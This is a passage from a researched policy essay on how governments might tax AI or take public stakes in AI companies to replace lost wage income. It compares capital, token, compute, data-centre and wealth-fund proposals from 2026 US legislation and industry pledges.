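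Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, and thinks the capital share could settle at 60% or 70%. He also argues that capital taxes would hurt workers before the labour share got that low. Savers want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. If a tax pushes the return below that, they invest less until machines are scarce enough for the return to recover, and workers with fewer machines earn less. This is a good argument against taxing the normal return while most people still live on wages, but it is weaker against taxes on rents, or once most people live on state payments.

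Taxing AI capital may be justified even during the transition. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that such a tax becomes worthwhile once AI has lowered office workers' pay so far that they consider manual jobs. Before that point, the best policy in its model is to subsidise AI and tax other machines. A basic income does not change the result.

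### Capital flight

Owners can move investment to another country more easily than workers can move their families. They rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Trammell and Patel compare two countries that start with equal capital, one of which then raises its tax on capital. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all the earnings into the lower-tax country, that country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about a year. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, and some might operate in international waters or in space.

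Norway's wealth tax revenue rose from 27 billion kroner in 2022 to a projected 34 billion in 2025, even though many rich Norwegians left the country in recent years, according to *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026). Rising asset prices and a broad base of moderately wealthy taxpayers made up for the departures. Wossnig cites research in which each percentage point of wealth tax reduced the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. Wossnig's simulation therefore assumes that each point moves 2% of household shareholdings offshore, so a 3% tax would drive out about 6%, and people would declare roughly 2% less of the rest. In the simulations, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, whereas income tax with a basic income barely changed it. No country's wealth is nearly that evenly spread, so the size of the effect is much less credible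 than its direction.

All these figures come from economies in which capital needs workers. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have proposed a global minimum tax on wealth, which would remove the advantage of moving. France rejected a national version partly for fear that capital would leave. Trammell and Patel expect agreement on a global tax to become harder as AI advances. Tax havens stay small today because they have few people, but a country that drew in most of the world's robots could outgrow all the others combined, and no one could pressure it into joining. That is a reason to negotiate before AI does most of the work. Consumption taxes need less coordination because governments collect them where people live and shop.

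### What each tax would have to raise

The test bill is 10% of GDP. If the labour share fell to 20%, the government might also have to replace lost wage taxes, bringing the total to 20% of GDP in the worst case calculated earlier. The rates below would come on top of existing taxes and are calculated as if nobody changed their behaviour to avoid them.

| Tax base | Size, % of GDP | Rate for the test bill | Rate for the worst case |
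|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 67 | 15% | 30% |
| Personal income | 80 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Capital income, if the labour share is 20% | 57 | 18% | 35% |
| AI rents, if they are a quarter of output | 25 | 40% | 80% |
| AI rents, if they are an eighth of output | 12.5 | 80% | Impossible |
| Land and other natural resources | 5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The capital row leaves out depreciation and existing taxes on production, which together make up about 23% of US GDP. With today's labour share of about 57%, only about 20% of GDP would remain, and covering the test bill would take a 50% tax on that remainder, on top of existing taxes. Faster wear on AI hardware would shrink this base further.

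The 15% rate for consumption is also optimistic. Because of exemptions, reduced rates and evasion, the average OECD country collects only somewhat more than half of what its value added tax would raise if it applied in full to all consumption. With losses that large, the required rate would be more than 25%. Still, consumption and personal income are the only tax bases in the table that could cover the test bill from today's economy at rates close to those some other rich countries already charge.

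A 4% tax on AI capital would cover the $3.2 trillion only if the taxable capital, including the year's return, came to $80 trillion, or two and a half times US GDP. At 11%, about $30 trillion would be enough.

### Who the treasury would depend on

A consumption tax would keep every citizen a taxpayer, but it would not restore the leverage wage earners have. A person living on the $12,000 payment would hand back about $1,565 of it through a 15% tax on purchases. They could not threaten to withhold that money, because the state could stop the payment first. Shops would collect the tax, so officials would not need to register or visit people as tax collectors did in Kananga. Printing the tax on every receipt would at least help people notice it, and in the Kampala game citizens held leaders to a higher standard when they could see the tax. The tax would matter more to people who also had income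 from savings or shares.

Taxing a few AI companies would make the government dependent on them for revenue. If they paid the whole test bill and no other revenue fell, they would supply about 38% of federal receipts, more than the roughly 30% Norway gets from oil. A finance minister would then have reason to worry about any safety rule that cut their profits, as American states worried about Philip Morris. A broad tax on capital would spread the dependence over more owners, though less so if ownership became concentrated.

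Taxing capital might also protect its owners from the government. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (2026) models a ruler who may seize private capital. Shifting a small amount of tax from wages to capital reduces the ruler's incentive to seize capital, because less of the return is left to take. This holds if the wage tax is below the rate that would raise the most revenue at a given wage, which is 67% if the elasticity of labour supply is 0.5. But this shift would be impossible in an economy without wages, because there would be no wage tax to cut.

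## Taxes on chips, data centres and tokens

Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. But a government could already tax the chips and electricity they use, or the amounts they bill their customers.

### From the chip to the invoice

Every AI service runs on chips, which use electricity to do the computation a model needs to produce tokens. Customers pay for the tokens directly or through a subscription. A government could tax any stage of this process.

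| What the government taxes | Who pays the tax office | Who probably bears the cost | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Data centre owners | Owners while chips are scarce, customers later | Keep the chips in another country |
| Electricity used | Data centre operators | Owners while chips are scarce, customers later | Run the models abroad |
| Computation done | Cloud companies and other operators | Owners while chips are scarce, customers later | Run the models abroad or on computers nobody has registered |
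| Tokens sold | AI developers | Mostly customers, if competitors pay the tax too | Run a downloaded model in-house; under-report tokens |
| AI revenue | AI developers | Mostly customers, if competitors pay the tax too | Bundle AI with other products; sell cheaply to an affiliate |

A tax on computing falls first on data centre owners and later on their customers, because data centres take time to build. While chips are scarce, the price of an hour of computing depends on what customers will pay for a limited number of hours. Owners cannot charge more just because they owe a tax, so the tax comes out of their profits. Over several years, investors respond by building less, and prices rise.

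Taxing chips has a different effect from taxing their use. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls these the stock and flow versions of a compute tax, and opposes both because they reduce output. Suppose the government charges 4% a year on a $30,000 chip. The owner owes $1,200 whether the chip runs day and night or sits idle, so the owner still has reason to keep it busy but less reason to buy another. A charge for each hour of computing also discourages buying chips, and it makes owners turn down jobs worth less than the charge.

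Electricity is the easiest of the five to measure. Growiec and colleagues point out that meters already record it, whereas a robot tax would need new rules about what counts as a robot.

### Counting tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez make the most detailed case for a token tax. Their tax would be a percentage of what a provider bills for tokens. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would owe it, and only on sales to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. The customer's country would collect it, so providers could not avoid it by moving their data centres to a tax haven.

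Each developer's software splits text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can be twenty tokens in one model and thirty in another. The count also varies between languages, so a flat charge per token would make speakers of some languages pay more for the same answer. *Position* therefore proposes separate rates for different model families and languages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the conservative think tank American Action Forum, doubts that officials could even identify a single token.

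Developers could also cheat. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it without seeing it. A developer could bill a customer for 5,000 tokens and report 3,000 to the tax office, or charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. Irwin, Wu and Barez want the cloud company whose servers run the model to check the count in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
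2. If it can't confirm the count, it applies a "norm" rate based on the average number of tokens that kind of model uses. Norway deals with oil companies in a similar way, by taxing their oil at a price that officials set.
3. If that fails too, the developer has to show an outside auditor how its model produced the tokens.

They concede that nobody has yet made the first two stages work, so any audit today would have to go straight to the third, which developers are most likely to resist because it exposes trade secrets. The cloud company is also not always independent of the developer. Google runs its own models on its own servers, and Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

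A percentage tax needs much less of this machinery than the proposal suggests. Tax offices already audit sales using invoices and bank records, and a developer that bills customers $1 million owes tax on $1 million however many tokens it counted. Token counts matter mainly when there is no price per token, as with monthly subscriptions that include other products, free chatbots funded by advertising, and a developer's use of its own models.

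Companies that run AI themselves are harder to tax. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published, and run it on their own machines. There is then no sale to tax and no cloud company to keep a log. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the chips, both of which are still research topics. The incentive to switch to open-weight models would grow with the tax rate, so a tax that was easy to collect at 3% might not be at 30%.

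### Whether businesses should pay

Most of the work AI could take over happens inside businesses, and economists have a standard objection to taxing AI there. Suppose an AI service can do a job for $95 that a clerk does for $100. A 10% token tax raises the price of the AI to $104.50, so the company keeps the clerk. The job then uses $100 of resources instead of $95, and the government collects no token tax on it. According to TaxProf Blog, many economists conclude that governments should let businesses use as much AI as they find profitable and then tax the profits. Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, a Washington research institute, likewise want to separate AI that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital.

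The example changes if the clerk's wages are already taxed. Suppose $25 of the $100 goes to the government in payroll and income tax. The clerk then values the time at only $75, but because of the tax the company buys the $95 AI service. A tax that raised the price of the AI service above $100 would correct this mistake. Representative Greg Casar of Texas defends his bill on these grounds, and *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the tax as helping to cancel out a tax break for automation. Lower taxes on wages would have the same effect, but the government would lose revenue it is trying to replace.

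Irwin, Wu and Barez present the token tax as a way to tax machines as heavily as the workers they replace, but they exempt business use, which is where the replacement happens. This leaves a consumption tax on chatbots and similar services. A general consumption tax would raise far more and would not require defining a token.

Growiec and colleagues use a different argument to favour subsidising AI at first and taxing it later. In their model of office and manual workers, the government wants to help the worse-paid group but can only see what people earn. If office workers make $50 an hour and manual workers $25, a manual worker earns $1,000 in 40 hours. An office worker could earn the same in 20 hours, enjoy the free time and collect the support meant for manual workers. This temptation limits how generous the support can be. If AI pushes the office wage down to $40, matching the manual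 worker's income takes 25 hours. The temptation shrinks and support can be more generous, so the government gains from encouraging AI.

Once office wages fall below manual wages, the same argument applies in reverse. If an office worker now earns $20 an hour, or $800 a week, a manual worker on $25 an hour can earn the same in 32 hours. If the office wage fell to $15, the manual worker would need only 24 hours, so it would be harder to help office workers without manual workers cutting their hours to claim the help too. The best policy is then to tax AI and subsidise manual work and other machines. Governments could watch wage data for signs of the switch. But the model needs two groups of workers who still earn something, so it is of little use for an economy in which robots do the manual work as well.

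### A tax base that could shrink

A token tax may also lose its base as AI advances. Growiec and colleagues separate income from AI software and income from the chips and robots that run it. In the short run, taxing the software could reduce inequality more than taxing capital, because fewer people own AI software than own capital. Developers may be keeping prices low to win customers, which would mean that the software's share of income has yet to peak. But once hardware is the bottleneck, that share tends to zero, and revenue from taxing the software would become negligible relative to the economy.

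A real token tax would not fade quite that fast. The price of a token has to cover the chip and the electricity as well as the software, so a percentage of that price would tax some of the hardware owners' income. It would miss hardware that companies use for themselves, which could be most of the hardware in an economy full of robots. Taxes on chips or data centres would track hardware owners' income more closely.

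The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a chip performs. *Position* accepts that FLOPs are easier to audit but argues that they poorly measure the work AI displaces. If a developer produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a FLOP tax falls by half even though the tokens replace just as much human work. A tax set as a percentage of the token price has nearly the same weakness, because if competition makes the developer pass on the saving, the price falls and so does the tax.

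### What American lawmakers have proposed

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, sell access to them or modify them. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or, if larger, 3% of what it receives for AI services plus certain deals with affiliated companies. Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passes 5%, and all the money would go to a trust fund for public jobs.

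For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, the 3% calculation always gives the larger tax. The token calculation applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, for example because the company gives many of them away. It is not entirely clear which tokens count, because PRIA counts tokens processed while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar refers to tokens sold. If the bill counts every token processed, it would also tax the AI systems that developers use to monitor other AI systems, except where a research exemption applies.

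With open-weight models, the company that uses the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This closes part of the gap left by in-house use. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a company that hires fewer people than it once would have leaves little evidence of why.

The bill's unemployment trigger uses U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none. It stops counting people in the second group once they have gone a year without searching. If AI did most paid work, many people might give up for good, and the measured rate could fall while the number of people without work kept rising.

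Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would tax data centres instead. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* describes an annual tax on their operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit" rate. A company that uses its own data centre has no receipts from it to tax, so the government would set a minimum taxable amount for the largest companies. It would add up part of the cost of the building and equipment, the year's rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin. If that came to $500 million and the company reported receipts of $50 million, it would pay tax on $500 million. The minimum would apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that do most of their work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

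The plan would exempt equipment from before 2024 for all but the largest companies. It would tax services sold to Americans from data centres in space, but it leaves open how to treat those in other countries, which is the more pressing gap. Michel (2026), a tax analyst at Cato, objects that a tax on receipts can exceed a company's profit. At a 3% rate, a data centre with $100 million of receipts would owe $3 million whether its profit was $2 million or $20 million. The tax would therefore be hardest on operators with thin margins, not on the companies with the largest rents.

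Wyden would also end several tax breaks for new data centres. The main one is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting $1 billion of equipment saves $210 million in tax either way, but getting the saving all at once is worth about $26 million more than getting it in five equal yearly parts, if money earns 7%. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would end this break for AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. According to the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, the bill counts a data centre as an AI data centre if AI makes up at least 20% of its use, but lets those with a high environmental rating keep the break.

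Ending the break would raise the tax on ordinary returns as well as on rents, because the immediate deduction keeps a cash-flow tax from discouraging investment. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Tax Foundation therefore prefers to tax the resulting profits, and warns that both plans could push data centres abroad. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute shares that worry, but would start by abolishing data centre subsidies because he thinks companies will build without them.

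Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposes a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. American data centres used about that much in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more today. It would hardly slow AI. A chip that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, would cost one cent more per hour to run, which is half a percent of the price if it rents for $2 an hour. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a similar energy tax alongside a wealth tax.

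Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create an AI Horizon Fund. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The Treasury would lend the fund $30 billion to start. Among other things, the fund would pay for training and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of former wages for 26 weeks. The advertising tax might well be the steadiest source of revenue at first, since leading AI developers have no profits yet.

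Kelly's tax on AI use avoids the word "token" but has its own measurement problem. The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill defines a unit of computation as 10 kilobytes of data. That is about 1,700 words of plain English text. A one-minute video might be 50 megabytes, or 5,000 units. The tax on a trivial clip of that size would be 5,000 times the tax on a 1,700-word legal opinion, even if the opinion took far more work.

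### What the taxes would raise

There is no official total for AI sales, so the calculation below assumes that taxable sales in the United States are $100 billion a year. It then uses $700 billion, roughly what Senate staff expect the biggest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026. The last row assumes that AI cuts the labour share to 20% and that all $11.8 trillion of lost wages becomes AI sales.

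| Tax | Revenue a year | Share of the test bill | Rate needed to pay the whole test bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (Salinas) | $1.76 billion | 0.06% | $18 per kilowatt-hour |
| 3% of $100 billion in AI sales | $3 billion | 0.1% | 3,200% |
| 3% of $700 billion in AI sales | $21 billion | 0.7% | 457% |
| 3% of $11.8 trillion in AI sales | $354 billion | 11% | 27% |

On the assumed sales of $100 billion, a 3% tax would raise enough to pay each American adult $11 a year. Even if sales were seven times as large, it would raise only enough to pay $78. The taxes might be worth having for smaller purposes, such as retraining or extra help for people who lose their jobs early on. Gordon and Patel warn that a special AI tax would also slow adoption.

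In an economy where AI did most paid work, a token or revenue tax could pay a substantial share of the test bill, but only if AI were expensive. If competition made it cheap, most of the $11.8 trillion would never appear as sales, and a 27% rate would encourage every large company to run its own models.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but the 2026 bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee and in line to chair it, which gives his plan the best chance of a hearing. The party has no agreed position. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it, and Casar's had three by late August.

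Republicans in Congress have said little about taxing AI, according to Leddy in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. Democrats could pass a tax bill in the Senate with a simple majority under budget rules, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Ending tax breaks for data centres looks more achievable than any new tax, because it also appeals to people who dislike AI taxes, such as Lincicome.

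Public opinion is unlikely to be the obstacle to these taxes. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Some people in the industry also accept the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, has said his company would pay 10% on its tokens, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Bill Gates also wants a tax on tokens and robots.

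### Selling permits instead

A tax raises the price of AI and lets companies decide how much to build. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, would have governments set the quantity. Growiec and colleagues describe its 2026 plan, in which countries agree to confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap how many chips and robots it can produce. Companies bid for permits to build them and can trade the permits afterwards. The government pays out the proceeds equally as a "Citizen's Dividend".

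Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to make and will earn its owner $50,000 over its life, after subtracting running costs and discounting for the wait. Bidders would pay up to $30,000 for a permit to make one. Without a cap, that $30,000 would attract more chipmakers until the extra supply removed most of it. Much of the government's revenue therefore comes from scarcity that the cap creates. At $30,000 a permit, the government would have to sell about 107 million permits a year to cover the test bill, far more than the number of chips the industry now makes.

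Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a basic income that grows with the proceeds. The tax is harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because the company pays before it builds anything and inspectors only have to watch the zones. But ownership of the chips stays as concentrated as before. The plan also depends on countries agreeing to the cap, since the chips would go elsewhere if one country acted alone.

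### Records, brakes and the treasury's interest

Any of these taxes would give the government more information about AI. To collect a tax on chips, officials would need a list of who owns them, and the same list would show who could train a dangerous model. Casar argues that a tax on tokens is practical because AI companies already meter them to bill their customers. A register of chips would be fairly harmless to privacy, but logs of individual token use would be much riskier, because the government could learn a lot about its critics from what they asked an AI for.

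A tax also lets the government slow AI down, but only slightly at the rates now proposed. If the price of AI halves every year, a 3% tax delays the fall by about two weeks, and a one-year delay would take a 100% tax. H.R. 10044 would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. In an arms race, the Treasury would probably use that power to suspend or lower the tax. A cap on chips works at once, and the government does not have to guess how buyers will respond to a price. Neither a tax nor a cap distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, though the government could charge less for models that pass outside safety audits, much as Warner's bill rewards efficient buildings. This would work only as well as the audits.

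Revenue creates the opposite pressure, because a treasury that depends on a token tax earns more when people use more tokens. It therefore has the same reason to resist rules that slow AI as a treasury that depends on AI profits. At $3 billion a year, or 0.06% of federal receipts, this incentive would be negligible, but it would become serious at about the point where the tax could pay for a welfare state.

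Selling permits would still give the government a financial incentive to loosen the cap. If selling 10% more permits lowered their price by 5%, the government would earn 4.5% more. Stopping sales entirely would end that income and any Citizen's Dividend paid directly from it. The government could weaken this incentive by investing the proceeds and paying the dividend out of the returns, so that a pause in permit sales would not stop the payments.

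## Public ownership of AI companies

A government earns money from permits only while companies keep building, but shares can pay their owners even during a pause. If a sovereign wealth fund owned part of the AI companies, the public would have a claim on their profits for as long as the fund kept the shares. Plans that American politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026 range from a gift of 5% of OpenAI to a compulsory transfer of half the industry.

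### How a fund gets shares and pays out

The most common way to get shares is to buy them, as Norway does with its oil money. A purchase redistributes nothing at first, because the sellers receive the full price. Fortune (2026) points out that owning AI shares would not in itself make the companies pay for the disruption they cause. Any gain comes later, from the returns on the shares. Suppose the Treasury borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and bought shares that returned 7% a year on average. After interest, the fund would have $25 billion a year, or $73 per American. If the shares fell by a quarter, the Treasury would own $750 billion of shares and still owe $1 trillion.

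Companies and their founders can also give shares away, which costs the public little beyond the donor's tax deduction, but the donor decides how much to give and on what terms. A government can also demand shares in return for help. The Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, largely in exchange for subsidies the government had already promised. Free Press Journal reports that the government also has stakes in IBM and several quantum computing and minerals firms.

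The last method is a tax paid in stock. For example, a company with 100 shares issues 100 new ones to the fund, so each existing share represents half as much of the company as before. No cash leaves the business, so even a company with no profits can pay.

A fund can pay people by passing on its dividends or selling some of its shares each year. Large funds often set one spending rate to cover both, as a percentage of their total value. If shares return 7% a year and inflation is 3%, a fund that spends 4% a year roughly keeps its purchasing power.

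### Why shares work as insurance

As Korinek and Lockwood argue, shares in AI companies insure households against losing their wages to AI, because the shares gain value as wages fall. The Treasury needs this insurance as much as households do, since it taxes wages more heavily than capital.

By a rough calculation, the public would need to own about a third of all the country's capital, of which AI companies are only a part, to replace the lost tax on wages and cover the test bill. Each dollar that moves from wages to profits costs the Treasury about 17 cents of tax, at the average rate ITIF uses. A fund that owned 17% of all capital would collect 17 cents of that dollar. If the labour share fell from 57% to 20%, the fund would gain the $2.0 trillion that the Treasury lost, before counting any tax on the new profits. Capital income would then be about 57% of GDP, so the fund could cover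 the test bill by owning another 17% or 18% of all capital.

To insure people against falling wages, a public fund also has to own the right assets. If hardware became the bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a fund that held shares only in AI developers could miss most of the gains. It would also earn little if competition made AI cheap, even though wages would still fall.

### Personal stakes and why people should not be able to sell them

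Under universal basic capital, people receive the income from their stakes directly, whereas politicians decide how to use the income from a state-run fund. Growiec and colleagues count universal basic capital among the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently once AI can do all essential work. By their formulas, dividing a tenth of the capital equally among everyone narrows the spread of capital income as much as taxing that income at 10% and sharing the revenue equally.

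Giving people shares in AI companies differs from giving them tax-funded payments more politically than financially. A legislature can cut a payment with an ordinary vote, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Shares are also harder for a company to escape than taxes, because its shareholders still own its next data centre if it builds it abroad.

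Personal stakes have to be unsellable because many people would have good reasons to sell. The $7 trillion fund that Senator Sanders proposes would be worth about $20,500 per American. Someone who owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% pays $1,000 a year in interest, while $5,000 of the stake would pay out $200 a year at 4%. It makes sense for that person to sell, but if millions did, the shares would end up with people who were already rich. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a little cash or put them into funds that later collapsed, and company managers and dealers bought much of the ownership.

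Alaska has a longer record with shares that people cannot sell. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by creating companies and giving each eligible person 100 shares in one of them. Congress banned sales for twenty years, then extended the ban indefinitely unless a company's shareholders vote to lift it. Alaska Natives still own the companies. But children born after the settlement got no shares of their own unless the existing shareholders voted to include them. A lasting scheme would need to take back each person's shares at death so that it could give shares to newborns.

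The ban on selling would also have to cover borrowing against the stake, or lenders would soon end up with the income. The ban would prevent people from cashing in their stake in an emergency or getting rid of shares in a failing company. Spreading every stake across the whole market would reduce the harm from any one company failing.

### Half the industry

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, enough at first for "more than $1,000 to everyone in America".

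According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would cover companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so it would reach many hardware owners as well as AI developers. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The telephone company AT&T took two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s, and it is hard to see how Google would separate AI from its search engine in three months. The tax would also apply to some companies that moved abroad to avoid it.

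A one-off levy on wealth discourages investment if people expect another. Sanders's levy would recur, because each new company would owe half its stock when it reached the threshold. If a start-up worth $4 billion increased its sales from $199 million to $200 million, its owners would lose about $2 billion. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that the levy would reach well beyond the leading firms. A phased-in threshold would be less harsh, but investors would still expect to lose half of any AI company that succeeded.

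The bill's formal title, given by FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), describes the levy as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". That label probably matters in court because the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, and a tax on owning shares might count as a direct tax.

Sanders's moral argument is that AI companies built their models from the books, posts and conversations of ordinary people. That supports sharing the gains, but the US government would keep the whole fund, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

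### Gifts from the companies

OpenAI calls the policy ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory". One of them is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The plan does not settle who would pay for the stake, and Tech Policy Press calls its mechanisms vague.

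In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

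Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a fund, subject to shareholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Brady's *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (2026) gives $2 trillion as the company's value in its planned stock market listing. If that were the baseline, the first 5% would be worth $100 billion, and at $3 trillion the fund could hold 7%, or $210 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about 20% of the shares are meant for the public good, including pledges by founders and employees.

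The public does not own any of this, however, because the fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic. Brady notes that the company's leaders can use the money as they see fit. They have ruled out spending it on lobbying or political donations. The shares would not give anyone outside the company a vote either, since Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, does not let a company vote its own shares through a subsidiary it controls.

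### The administration's ideas

President Trump said in June that a public stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", and Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts.

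Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children, created by the 2025 tax law. Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026) explains that any American citizen under 18 can have one, but only those born between 2025 and 2028 get $1,000 from the government. At a 7% annual return, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. A 4% annual payout would then provide about $135 a year.

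On 30 September 2026 the Treasury began to allow gifts of individual companies' stock, which children must keep for at least five years. The gifts have to go through a charity (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). They appeal to founders, Brady explains, because founders can deduct the stock's full market value without paying capital gains tax. Elon Musk and SpaceX, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI, have since promised two shares to every active Trump Account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). At the price Brady reported in October, two shares were worth about $296.

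These accounts come closer to universal basic capital than anything else in American law, but adults get nothing and richer families can add more. Donors also choose which company's shares a child owns and which children to favour. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, plans to focus more on families near the company's operations in central Texas, where SpaceX has faced lawsuits and protests. Parents who object to the company cannot keep its shares out of their child's account.

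None of the government plans had become law by early December 2026, and there was no sign of a deal between OpenAI and the administration. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee the day it was introduced. It had no co-sponsors, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Like the AI tax bills, it will expire when the current Congress ends, and a new version could face a veto. A small public stake looks more likely than a large one, because Trump and some of the companies have already supported the idea. Donations are moving faster than legislation. On 20 November, Bessent said that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, but he did not name the donor or the amount. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised about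 $93.5 billion when it went public.

### What the shares would pay

The table is based on a 4% payout shared among 342 million Americans. The third row applies Altman's 5% to all the companies in Sanders's estimate, which must be worth about $14 trillion in total if a 50% stake in them is worth $7 trillion.

| Fund | Value | Payment per American a year | Share of the test bill |
|---|---|---|---|
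| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $5 | 0.05% |
| 5% of Anthropic at $2 trillion | $100 billion | $12 | 0.1% |
| 5% of every company under the Sanders levy | $700 billion | $82 | 0.9% |
| 50% of every company under the Sanders levy | $7 trillion | $820 | 9% |

The last row falls short of Sanders's $1,000 because it assumes a 4% payout, while the bill would pay out 5%. At 5%, the payment is $1,023, and the fund would cover 11% of the test bill. A fund that paid the whole test bill at 4% would need $80 trillion, more than all the companies listed in the United States were worth at the end of 2025.

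The fund would also have to sell shares to raise cash, since companies without profits, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay no dividends. Distributing 5% of $7 trillion would mean selling up to $350 billion of shares a year, nearly four times what Anthropic raised when it went public. Sales on that scale would push share prices down and shrink the public's stake from 50% to about 30% after ten years. The stake could still grow in value if the companies did, but the public would have less voting power.

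AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq was about 12% below its October record, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026) reported that the main index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value in two months. If the fund had held $7 trillion at the peak, a 12% fall would have cut the $1,023 payment to about $900, and a 25% fall to $768.

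Averaging softens such a shock. If the fund paid 5% of its average value over five years, and was worth $7 trillion in the first four, a 25% fall in the fifth would at first reduce the payment only to $972. The rest of the cut would follow over the next four years unless prices recovered.

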